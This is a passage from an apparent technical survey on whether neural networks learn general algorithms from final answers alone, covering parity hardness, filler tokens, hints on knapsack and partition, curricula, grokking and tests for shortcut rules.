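Multiplying out the product gives a $z^{20}$ term, because 3 + 5 + 12 = 20, but no $z^{21}$ term. Replacing $z$ with a large power of two turns this into a product of whole numbers, which TC⁰ circuits can compute in fixed depth. The TC⁰ limit therefore doesn't rule out any of these problems, although membership in TC⁰ doesn't guarantee that a transformer of modest width can solve them.

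A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve every satisfiability instance in a single pass. If it could, all of NP would lie in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits, which is even less plausible than NP lying in P/poly. The TC⁰ limit doesn't apply to networks that run more layers on longer inputs, as a graph network can, or that generate intermediate results before answering.

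## Training on answers alone

A network may be able to represent a procedure and still not learn it from answers. For example, Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights on the 3SUM problem, using ten million lists of digit tuples, each labelled with whether some three tuples add up to zero modulo 10 in every digit. With three-digit tuples and lists of length 6, the network learned to answer directly after reading the list. At length 12, it reached only 66 percent accuracy after 25 passes over the data. Pfau and colleagues call this near random, which suggests that one label was more common than the other.

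Other networks read a row of dots between the list and the answer. These filler tokens carry no information, but each gives the network one more position at which to compute. In half of the training examples, the dots were replaced by worked steps that gave, for every pair of tuples, either their sum or the name of a third tuple that completed a match. In a two-digit example, (7, 3) and (2, 7) add up to (9, 0), and (1, 0) completes the match. Each pair's entry is independent of the others, so the network can compute them in parallel at different dots. When tested with dots only, this network scored 100 percent at length 12 after five passes over the data.

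Pfau and colleagues then removed the worked steps from training and kept the dots. At length 14, accuracy stayed near 71 percent in all three runs.

The gap between 66 and 100 percent could come from the extra positions or the worked steps, because the better network's training data had both. The result at length 14 is easier to interpret. A network trained with worked steps at that length still reached 98 percent when the researchers cut the number of dots to 60 percent and retrained only its last attention layer. So weights that solve the problem with dots exist, but training on answers alone did not find them.

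This doesn't explain why the network without dots failed at length 12. Suitable weights may not exist, or training may not have found them. There is some evidence that training was at least partly responsible, since networks gave better direct answers at length 8 when their training data also included worked steps. Longer training on answers alone might have succeeded.

The type of worked steps also mattered. In another version, the steps checked the triples one digit at a time and dropped a triple at the first mismatch, so later steps depended on earlier results. After training on a mixture of these steps and dots, eight of nine networks did no better with dots than networks that answered directly.

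### Why the gradient reveals so little about parity

Parity is the simplest problem for which such failures have a mathematical explanation. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label depends on a hidden subset $S$ of the positions. The label $h_S(x)$ is 1 if the bits at those positions include an even number of ones and −1 if the number is odd. The network is given the strings and labels but not the subset.

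Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on $S$. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the average of $(f_w(x) - h_S(x))\,\nabla f_w(x)$ over all strings. The hidden subset affects only the term

$$c_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(x)\,\nabla f_w(x)\big].$$

For any two different subsets, the labels agree on exactly half of the strings. If each labelling is written as a vector with one entry per string, the $2^d$ labellings are therefore at right angles to one another, like the axes of a coordinate system, and $c_S$ measures how far the network's gradient points along axis $S$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components add up to the squared length of the whole:

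$$\sum_S \lVert c_S\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert\nabla f_w(x)\rVert^2.$$

There are $2^d$ subsets, so the average squared component is only $2^{-d}$ times the right-hand side. For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically about 33,000 times smaller than the gradient of the network's output on a single string. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt{B}$ times the single-string gradient, so the batch would need around a billion examples, about as many as there are 30-bit strings, for the subset-dependent part to stand out from the error.

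The calculation applies to any network trained with gradients, so a larger or deeper one doesn't avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every possible subset. At around 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

The labels contain enough information to identify the subset, but averaging the examples into one gradient hides that information. Each labelled string is a linear equation modulo 2 about which positions belong to the subset, and a program can solve a few more than 30 such equations almost instantly by Gaussian elimination.

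Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that gradient descent can avoid the difficulty and learn parities in polynomial time if each step uses very few examples and the starting weights are chosen carefully. These weights do not depend on the hidden subset. More generally, they proved that a suitable starting network can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. However, the starting weights in effect contain a learning algorithm, which the training steps then run, so the result doesn't imply that a network starting from ordinary random weights is likely to succeed.

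Small hidden subsets are much easier to learn. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the signal in the gradient is far larger. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of networks learn the parity of $k$ hidden bits out of $n$, and that on small instances they take roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this type.

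A one-layer transformer can learn the parity of two bits from labels alone. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) proved this in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* for the problem of deciding whether the letter changes an even number of times in a string of a's and b's. The answer is yes exactly when the first and last letters are the same, so the problem doesn't require counting the changes.

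### What parity has to do with partition

For long lists of small numbers, a perfect split almost always exists if the total is even and never exists if it is odd, so the parity of the numbers' last binary digits nearly always determines the answer. A network that couldn't learn parity would score about 50 percent on such lists, even though the table of reachable sums solves them easily. Any general algorithm for partition must also reject every list with an odd total, whatever the size of the numbers.

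Whether the gradient argument applies to partition depends on how the network receives the numbers. Suppose a feed-forward network receives twenty ten-bit numbers as 200 separate bits. The relevant bits are always the last digits, but the network has no built-in way to distinguish them. If its random starting weights treat all inputs alike, these 20 positions are on average exactly as hard to learn as any other 20. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 positions out of 200, so the signal is again tiny. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) describes a theorem to this effect for large batches and gradients of limited precision. The theorem requires the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits to both grow with the input.

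If the network instead receives each number as a single quantity, the label is a periodic function of the total, flipping each time the total rises by one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar limit on the gradient for periodic functions of a weighted sum with hidden weights. Their theorem assumes smoothly distributed inputs, but whole numbers are discrete, so it is only suggestive here.

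A transformer can learn a vector for each possible number and use it wherever that number appears in the list. Once it has learned which numbers are odd, it only has to compute the parity of a set of bits, one per number, all of which matter. Chou and Hoang's small transformers sometimes learned to do this for lists of five numbers.

### The parity of all the bits

The parity of an entire string is a single fixed function, so a result averaged over hidden subsets doesn't establish how hard that function is to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a suitable recurrent network can solve the problem.

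For feed-forward networks with one hidden layer, the answer depends on the starting weights. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the parity of the string is the product of its bits. Each hidden unit begins with a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. If every weight is also 1 or −1, this sum equals $d$ minus twice the number of positions where $w$ and $x$ differ, and therefore

$$\prod_i x_i = \Big(\prod_i w_i\Big)(-1)^{(d - w\cdot x)/2}.$$

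The sum determines the parity before any training, so the network only has to learn how to combine its units' outputs. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a network with enough hidden units learns the task perfectly from these starting weights in a polynomial number of steps. When the weights start from a normal distribution, the sum no longer determines the parity. The same researchers proved that, in this case, gradient descent with a little added noise and one particular loss does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

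No comparable theorem settles the matter for transformers. They can represent the function, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) reviews several constructions, including some with only two layers. Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that training has trouble finding weights that compute the function because tiny changes to those weights destroy the solution.

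Hahn and Rofin start from the fact that flipping any one bit flips the parity. Softmax attention averages over the input, so in a long string one bit usually has only a small effect on the vectors at other positions. The network has to amplify this effect, and it can do so with layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed spread. But this also amplifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that for a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, random changes to the weights, however small, substantially alter the output on average once the input is long enough. Gradient descent therefore has to find the right weights very precisely. If it finds them only approximately, the network may work at the training length but fail on longer strings.

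The theorem describes the loss around a solution in the limit of very long inputs, not the path that training takes, so it doesn't prove that training must fail at a given length. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and some runs succeeded, including 39 at length 25. In these runs, the loss dropped suddenly, just as the solution's sensitivity to changes in the weights jumped.

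*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) reports a worse result for two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained on the final answer alone, they did no better than chance at any length, even with extra blank positions. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and Hahn and Rofin excluded failed runs from their analysis, so success at 25 bits may be possible but unreliable. When the two-layer network also received hints and each position could see later positions as well as earlier ones, it was nearly perfect on strings of up to almost 200 bits. As with 3SUM, the network could represent a solution that it did not learn from answers alone.

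A network may also learn a different rule that fits the training labels. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on bit strings of a fixed length with 10 to 20 ones, then tested them on strings with 1 to 30. The networks did badly when the number of ones was outside the training range. Anil and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to count the ones and compare the count with a set of thresholds, a rule that fits every training label but leaves the answer undefined for other counts.

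*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) found something similar in a feed-forward network trained on the parity of 15 bits. When training covered only shorter inputs, a simpler formula, whose terms each multiply fewer bits, gave the same labels as the product of all 15. The shorter the training inputs were, the more the network relied on these terms and the less on the full product.

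### Networks built like the algorithm

One way to make the right procedure easier to find is to build part of it into the network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call a match between a network's structure and an algorithm algorithmic alignment. They treat the network as $n$ modules, each of which has to learn one step $f_i$ of the algorithm. If learning step $f_i$ takes $C(f_i)$ examples, the alignment value is any $M$ with

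$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i) \le M.$$

A small $M$ means that a few easily learned steps are enough. Shortest paths are a good example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the best known distance to each node $u$:

$$\text{dist}(u) \leftarrow \min_v \big(\text{dist}(v) + \text{cost}(v, u)\big).$$

A graph network already loops over rounds and neighbours, so it only has to learn the addition and the minimum, whereas a feed-forward network has to learn the whole computation, with separate weights for every pair of nodes.

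Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers their bound on the number of examples needed, but the proof assumes that the modules are trained one after another, with the correct output for each. Those outputs are hints, so the theorem doesn't cover training on answers alone, although their experiments do.

The researchers compared three kinds of network, tuning each until it fitted its training set perfectly. One task was to find the difference between the largest and smallest of 25 values. A feed-forward network was right on 9 percent of new inputs. A network that processes each value separately with the same weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second network was right on 96 percent. When the researchers sorted the values first, the feed-forward network became perfect, because it only had to subtract the value at one end of the list from the value at the other.

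In finding the two elements farthest apart, the network that processes each element separately and adds up the results fell to 21 percent accuracy. Graph networks, which compare pairs of elements, scored over 90 percent. On a shortest-path problem, graph networks needed at least four rounds to do well.

Xu and colleagues also designed a network for subset sum, with zero as the target. Each instance had six integers between −200 and 200, and the training set had 40,000 instances, half with each label. They limited the number of easy cases, such as lists containing a zero or a pair of numbers that cancel. The network passes each of the 63 non-empty subsets to the same small recurrent network and takes the maximum of the results. It was right on 98 percent of test instances, and the other designs did much worse.

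This is a success for training on answers alone, because the labels didn't identify which subset summed to zero. But the researchers had built the search into the network, so the network only had to learn to recognize a sum of zero. For 20 numbers, the same design would have to process about a million subsets per instance.

The graph network probably failed because its nodes stood for the six numbers, while solving subset sum by dynamic programming requires a table with an entry for every reachable sum. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to subset sum being NP-hard and, they write, beyond dynamic programming. That explanation doesn't work here, because the table of reachable sums is a dynamic program, and for six numbers of this size it has at most 2,401 entries.

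A suitable structure can also help a network handle longer inputs. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that repeatedly applies the same rule across a string of bits. After training on 16-bit strings, it made no errors on parity tests with strings of up to a million bits. However, its training targets included the parity up to each position, which can be computed from the previous parity and the current bit. The network was therefore trained on each step of the procedure, not just the final answer.

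### Starting with easier instances

A curriculum is a training schedule that moves from easy instances to hard ones. It can work with final answers alone, and it should help a great deal with parity. The gradient argument assumes that every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each of 30 bits is instead 1 with probability 1/30, more than a third of the strings contain exactly one 1, and the label of such a string shows whether the position of that 1 belongs to the hidden subset. A network could learn the relevant positions from these strings before moving on to uniformly random ones. For partition, a curriculum would similarly begin with lists in which most of the numbers are even.

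*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists parity among the problems for which earlier papers proved that curricula help in training from scratch. It also gives a general calculation of the possible gain. If learning the final task directly takes $N$ examples, and each of a curriculum's $L$ stages takes about $N^{1/L}$, the curriculum takes about $L \cdot N^{1/L}$ examples in total. With $N = 10^{12}$ and six stages, that is about 600 examples instead of a trillion.

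They prove gains of this kind for transformers that write out their reasoning and receive a reward when the result is correct, which isn't training on answers alone. The calculation also requires each stage to prepare the network well for the next. This is plausible for a parity curriculum that adds one hidden position at a time. For 3SUM, the obvious curriculum would start with lists of length 6 and lengthen them, but a network could solve length 6 with a rule that is of little use at length 12.

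### Long delays before success

Training can also appear to fail for a long time before it works. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of a few hidden bits, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The weights on the relevant bits grew steadily from the start, but the loss and error rate did not reflect this until late. Their analysis rules out the explanation that the network found the solution by random search.

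A different delay, known as grokking, occurs when a network fits its training set early but becomes accurate on new instances only much later. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, studied it on one step of the Collatz function, which halves an even number and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n + 1$. The transformers read an integer below about 200,000 as a string of digits and wrote the digits of the result. In the main comparison, which was between bases 6 and 8, every network fitted its training set within 1,500 training steps. Accuracy on new integers rose at about the same time if the training set contained enough different integers; otherwise it rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed low throughout.

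Reaching 90 percent accuracy within 30,000 steps required about 400 integers in base 6, about 6,200 in base 8 and about 7,300 in base 2. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer, because of how carries work when a number is tripled. For example, tripling the digit 2 and adding the incoming carry gives 6, 7 or 8. In base 6, the outgoing carry is 1 in every case. In base 8, it is 0 or 1 depending on the incoming carry, so a change in the last digit can affect digits far to the left, and the network has a longer chain of steps to learn from the same kind of labels.

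The network also learned something useful during the delay. Gomezjurado Gonzalez kept the part of a trained base-8 network that processes the input and trained a new output part on 1,000 integers. The combined network reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 27 percent when the input part had random weights.

A generator that draws new instances at every step avoids grokking, because the network has no fixed training set to memorize. The flat stretch in the loss that Barak and colleagues found can still occur, even with unlimited data, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a network will never learn a problem. Training on several smaller versions of the problem first, and measuring how quickly the delay grows with size, gives a rough idea of how long to wait.

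## Adding steps or rewards to the answers

A network that makes no progress on answers alone can be trained for longer or given a richer training signal. Worked steps helped in Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM experiment with filler tokens. Their general benefit is harder to measure because researchers who add steps usually also redesign the network to follow them.

### The table as a hint

*KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on knapsack, subset sum and partition, with and without hints. The hints were the rows of the table that the textbook dynamic program fills in. Suppose a knapsack can hold a weight of 5 and the items are A (weight 2, value 3), B (weight 3, value 4), C (weight 4, value 8) and D (weight 1, value 2). Each row of the table makes one more item available, each column sets a weight limit, and each cell gives the best value that fits within that limit.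 Bold marks the cells where packing the new item improves the result.

| Weight limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 3 | **4** | **4** | **7** |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | **8** | **8** |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | **2** | 3 | **5** | 8 | **10** |

For the last cell, the program compares leaving D out with packing it. Leaving it out gives the 8 from the row above, and packing it gives 2 plus the 8 that fits in the remaining weight of 4. To find the packed items, the program starts from that cell and works upwards. The cell is bold, so D is in the knapsack and a weight of 4 remains. In the row above, the cell for 4 is also bold, so C is in too, and nothing else fits.

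Požgaj and colleagues trained one network to produce the rows, including which cells are bold, and a second to trace the solution back through them. Both were trained on up to 16 items, with weights from 1 to 8 and capacities up to 16. A third network was trained to mark the best selection directly, with only the correct selections as labels. For partition, the target is half the total. The exact-match scores, in percent, were as follows:

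| Problem | Numbers or items | Capacity or target | Answers only | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 16 | 16 | 38.5 | 90.1 |
| Knapsack | 16 | 64 | 25.0 | 49.5 |
| Knapsack | 32 | 32 | 0 | 51.0 |
| Knapsack | 64 | 16 | 3.1 | 61.5 |
| Knapsack | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Subset sum | 16 | 16 | 35.4 | 100 |
| Subset sum | 16 | 64 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| Subset sum | 32 | 32 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| Subset sum | 64 | 16 | 38.0 | 99.0 |
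| Subset sum | 64 | 64 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| Partition | 8 | 16 | 40.6 | 99.0 |
| Partition | 16 | 32 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Partition | 24 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Partition | 32 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

At the training size, hints made a large difference on all three problems. On larger instances, the benefit depended on whether the table gained rows or its rows became wider. The hinted networks solved 99 percent of subset sum instances with 64 numbers and a target of 16, but about a quarter with 16 numbers and a target of 64. The longer list adds rows of the same width as in training, while the larger target makes each row wider. In the partition tests, longer lists also widened the table, and training failed both with and without hints from 16 numbers on. Some of the scores in between are unreliable. For subset sum with 32 numbers, the hinted score had a standard deviation of 42 points across three runs.

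Some of the answers-only scores probably come from a trivial rule. On knapsack and subset sum with a capacity or target of 64, the scores did not vary between runs, as would happen if the network selected every item. A rough calculation for 64 items and a capacity of 64 supports this. The best selection contains about 37 percent of the items, so selecting all of them would give an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly selected items, of about 0.54, and the network scored 0.543. With 16 items, everything fits within 64 about a fifth of the time, so a rule like this can also produce a respectable exact-match score. The hinted networks' 25.5 percent on subset sum is therefore no better than such a rule.

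The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the two networks differed in design. The table-building network had one node for each column and received one item per step, along with the distance between any two columns. Its design therefore contained the loop over items and the layout of the table, while the answers-only network had none of this. With the same hints, making the network's outputs scale with the item values raised the hinted score on 32 knapsack items from 17.7 to 51.0 percent. Exact match also puts the answers-only network at a disadvantage, because it counts only the reference solution as correct. Many subset sum and partition instances have several solutions, and the answers-only network never trained on the table behind the reference.

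Hints didn't prevent shortcuts either. The second network did worse on larger instances when it received the item values, which it doesn't need to trace back through the table. Replacing that network with a hand-written tracing procedure raised the score for 64 items and a capacity of 16 only from 61.5 to 63.5 percent, so most of the remaining errors seem to be in the table.

### Sorting without hints

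Networks trained on answers alone can also outperform networks trained with hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) studied this in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, using CLRS, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms with hints for each. In its sorting tasks, the network points from each number to the one that precedes it in sorted order. Training lists had at most 16 numbers and test lists had 64. The scores below are percentages of individual outputs that are correct, not of whole lists. Some rows give a range for sorting because CLRS includes four sorting algorithms, which differ in their hints and number of steps.

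| Training | Sorting | Minimum | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, standard network | 69–81 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Standard hints | 32–80 | 97.8 | 74.6 |
| Hints with extra regularization | 93–95 | 99.4 | 89.7 |
| Answers only, redesigned network | 90.7 | 99.98 | 85.3 |
| The same, with a term for relative order | 98.7 | 99.99 | 87.1 |

Training with standard hints scored lower than training on answers alone for every task in this table. The gap was small for minimum and three of the sorting algorithms, but large for binary search and for heapsort, which scored 32.1 percent with hints and 68.5 percent without. This may be because hints force the network to follow a sequence of steps that doesn't suit it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova examined networks trained on insertion sort and found that the one trained without hints settled almost all its pointers within the first few steps,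 as if it were sorting in parallel. The one trained with hints changed its intermediate pointers more gradually, and its final answers often didn't match those pointers, so it may have learned the hints and the answers as two separate tasks.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) made better use of hints (third row of the table) by training the network to be insensitive to input changes that don't affect an algorithm's next step. A step of bubble sort, for example, compares just two numbers, so changing the others shouldn't affect it.

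Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's redesigned network still fed its intermediate predictions back into itself, as a hinted network does, but it wasn't trained to make those predictions match prescribed steps. It also no longer received the positions of the numbers in the list. The extra term in the last row compares each list with another that has the same relative order, and rewards similar internal vectors for corresponding numbers at every step. This term isn't a hint, because it doesn't prescribe any steps, but it does use the fact that the steps of any comparison sort depend only on the numbers' relative order.

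The network got 98.7 percent of pointers right, which is impressive but doesn't mean that it sorts nearly every list correctly. If errors were independent, it would sort only about 44 percent of lists of 64 numbers without a mistake. The true figure may be higher, since one misplaced number causes several wrong pointers. The network is also designed to compare elements directly and apply the same update in a loop, with more rounds for longer lists. The experiment therefore shows that answers can be enough when the design already supplies the loop, but not that an ordinary network would find the loop by itself. The redesign also didn't close the gap on every task. On Floyd–Warshall, which finds shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, the redesigned network scored 42.2 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for Bevilacqua and colleagues' method.

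At the other extreme, Yan and colleagues supplied both the steps and much of the structure of each algorithm. They trained networks on single operations, such as merging two sorted lists, and connected them by hand according to the algorithm's flow chart. After training on examples of size 8, these systems made no errors on merge sort with up to 100 numbers and almost none on shortest paths.

### When steps provably help

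For some classes of procedures, seeing the steps provably helps the learner. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied rules that repeatedly read a string of bits and append one more. After $T$ rounds, the last bit is the answer. In the simplest version, the rule is a linear threshold, which appends a 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits, plus a constant, is at least zero, and a 0 otherwise. The learner knows this form but not the weights.

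If the training data contain every appended bit, learning is easy. Each run gives $T$ examples of which bit the rule appends to a particular string, and each example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming finds such weights in polynomial time. With enough runs, these weights also produce the right final bit on nearly all new inputs from the same distribution.

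Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method, including gradient descent, can learn all such rules from data containing only the final bits, even to a fixed accuracy just above 50 percent. The proof assumes that polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates, at some fixed depth, are too hard to learn from examples, which would follow if RSA encryption is hard to break. A single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can compute any such circuit, so a method that learned the rules from the final bits would also learn the circuits.

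Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved the same hardness from a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. The improvement comes from a more compact way to fit a circuit into one threshold rule. Because the rule never changes, the bit from $k$ rounds ago always gets the same weight. If three gates run in rounds 1, 2 and 3, the connections from the first to the second and from the second to the third both span one round, so they must share a weight. If four gates run in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 7, all six gaps between them differ, so every connection can have its own weight. With this spacing, a circuit of $s$ gates needs only about $s^2$ rounds, whatever its depth, whereas the earlier construction grew exponentially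 with depth. Both constructions need a fixed program to re-encode the input first.

Answers alone sometimes give the learner enough information to determine an accurate algorithm. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. In the version that Joshi and colleagues use, a machine with 15 internal states has a table of 45 entries, and there are about $10^{88}$ possible tables. By their bound, about 41,000 random inputs with answers are enough to be 99 percent confident that any table fitting all of them is right on at least 99 percent of new inputs, however long the machine runs. But nobody knows an efficient way to find such a table from the answers. A complete trace of the machine's steps, including its states, makes this trivial because each step reveals one table entry, which the learner can copy.

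These theorems concern learning an unknown member of a large class, much as the parity results concern a hidden subset. They don't imply that a particular function, such as sorting, is hard to learn from answers. The positive results also require traces from the rule that the learner is trying to recover. Magen and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that had trained on 45,000 labelled images. They trained a single unit on 4,000 traces of the classifier's internal activity, and it agreed with the classifier on 99.5 percent of test images.

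### Learning from observed actions

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, used training data with more detail than answers but less than complete traces. A hand-designed expert does arithmetic on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol in it and moves. The data record what it read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state, which might store a carried digit. The researchers preferred these recordings to answers partly because of a 1967 theorem by Gold on the limits of learning from input-output pairs.

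The learner is a small controller with a vector $h$ as its memory. For each symbol $x$ that it can read, it has three matrices of trainable weights:

$$h_t = A_x h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{write scores} = B_x h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{move scores} = C_x h_{t-1}.$$

The controller writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. Since the grid stores the numbers, the controller's memory doesn't have to grow with their length. In the main experiments, the researchers also supplied the right size for $h$, giving it as many coordinates as the expert had states.

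The training numbers had at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. The binary controllers trained on as few as 25 recorded additions and 100 recorded multiplications, and the decimal controllers on 250 and 10,000. In several runs, though not with every training schedule, the controllers then matched every action of the expert on 5,000-digit additions and 1,000-digit multiplications, the longest tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes about 50 million actions, and the successful decimal controllers got all of them right. Ordinary recurrent networks also solved the longest binary problems tested, so the result doesn't depend on this particular controller.

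More than one procedure fits the short recordings. Papazov and colleagues constructed false controllers for binary arithmetic that reproduce every possible recording within the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. These need 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, only slightly more than the experts' 11 and 32. Some of the trained controllers were large enough to represent the false solutions, yet most of them still reached the test limits. Gradient descent evidently tends to find the right rule here, but nobody has explained why.

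The strongest evidence is eight proofs about machines extracted from trained controllers. Papazov and colleagues grouped a trained controller's nearly identical memory vectors into single states and read off an ordinary finite machine. For another version of the controller, they pushed the transition probabilities towards 0 or 1 and kept the most likely transitions. The proofs, generated by the AI model GPT-6 Astra, establish that the extracted machines behave correctly on inputs of every length. They cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, as well as a universal machine that can run any Turing machine written on its grid. The controller for the universal machine had learned from 75 recordings of only five programs. The extracted machines are therefore general algorithms, which gradient descent found with the help of recorded actions.

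The proofs extend to the neural controllers only under further assumptions. For the first extraction method, the controller's memory must keep following the extracted pattern on every valid input, however long. The pattern stopped changing after 23 sampled runs in one case, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. For the second method, the memory must always stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the vector that represents the correct state. If $\mu$ is the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other, and $\rho$ is the largest rounding error in a score, the controller always chooses correctly when

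$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

The difficult part is to guarantee one $\varepsilon$ for runs of unlimited length, because small errors could accumulate.

### Approximate steps and rewards on NP-hard problems

For NP-hard problems, the available steps often come from an algorithm that gives only approximate answers. In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, He and Vitercik (2025) tried to do better than such an algorithm by training a network on both its steps and exact answers. One of their problems was minimum vertex cover, which means finding the lowest-weight set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. A fast algorithm guarantees a cover with at most slightly more than twice the minimum weight. They designed a graph network that mirrors this algorithm and trained it on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, for which a solver could find optimal covers.

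In *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues used the same training graphs but had their network add nodes to the cover one at a time. They trained one version on optimal covers and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded low-cost covers. The table gives the cost of each network's cover relative to the algorithm's, so lower is better.

| Training | 16 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
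|---|---|---|
| He and Vitercik, optimal covers only | 1.142 | 1.095 |
| He and Vitercik, algorithm's steps only | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| He and Vitercik, both | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Schutz and colleagues, optimal covers only | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| Schutz and colleagues, reward only | 0.939 | 0.945 |

He and Vitercik's network matched the algorithm when trained with steps, and did better than the algorithm when optimal covers were added. But the steps may not have been necessary, since Schutz and colleagues' network, in the fourth row, did slightly better with optimal covers alone. This is probably because its design turns one large prediction into a series of small ones, so the network could take its earlier choices into account before making the next one. The costs are relative to an approximate algorithm, so they don't show how close any of the networks came to the optimum on large graphs.

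Rewards worked less well on other problems. Schutz and colleagues trained networks on travelling salesman problems with 20 cities. With 40 cities, the network that had learned from optimal tours produced tours 2.2 percent longer than the optimum, and the one trained only on rewards produced tours 3.0 percent longer. With 1,000 cities, the figures were 11.8 and 45.2 percent. A reward can also contain very little information. The network learned breadth-first search, an easy way of exploring a graph, perfectly by imitation. When it was rewarded only for a completely correct result, it reached perfect accuracy in one of five runs and zero in the other four. A reward based on how many nodes had the right distance from the start worked much better, but computing it requires the correct distances, so it still needs labels.

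A pretrained language model can also write a program to fit a set of examples. Its success would be only weak evidence of what a network can learn from the examples alone, because the model already learned about algorithms in pretraining.

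## Testing whether a general algorithm was learned

The tests that help to tell a general algorithm from a shortcut vary greatly in how much effort they take. It makes sense to start with those that take the least, because if a network fails them, the others are unnecessary.

Suppose a network is trained on lists of five random digits to return the second smallest. For 7, 2, 9, 4, 5 it correctly returns 4. But suppose it actually subtracts 2 from the average of the list, which gives 3.4 here, and returns the digit in the list closest to that. This rule is often right on random lists. The table shows how the rule performs when the list changes.

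| Change | List | Right answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 2, 9, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Longer list | 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, 1, 8, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Every number times 10 | 70, 20, 90, 40, 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Different order | 9, 5, 2, 7, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 added to every number | 107, 102, 109, 104, 105 | 104 | 104 |
| Consecutive numbers | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 5 |

### The tests in order

The first test is whether the network beats a trivial baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. This baseline has to be calculated separately for each test set because answer frequencies change with the length and range of the inputs. For the second smallest of five random digits, the most common answer is 2, and the baseline is 21 percent. Merely matching the baseline is no evidence that a network has learned anything. Beating it shows that the network has picked up something about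 the input, though this may be as simple as whether the total is odd or even.

The second test is to report the exact-match score alongside any average error. On the list of consecutive numbers, the rule in the example is off by only one, so its average error would be small. A low average error with a poor exact-match score indicates an approximation, like the pointer network's hulls that covered 99 percent of the area but were almost never completely right. A high exact-match score rules out such an approximation, but only for the kind of instance in the test set.

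The next test uses lists of lengths not seen in training, preferably several, so that any decline is visible. A pass rules out procedures that work at only one size, such as a fixed comparison for each pair of input slots. A failure is harder to interpret. The network may have learned the wrong rule, or it may have learned the right one but lost accuracy because attention spreads too thinly over a long list. For partition, where longer lists can be easier, a pass is weak evidence unless the network also beats the baseline at the new length.

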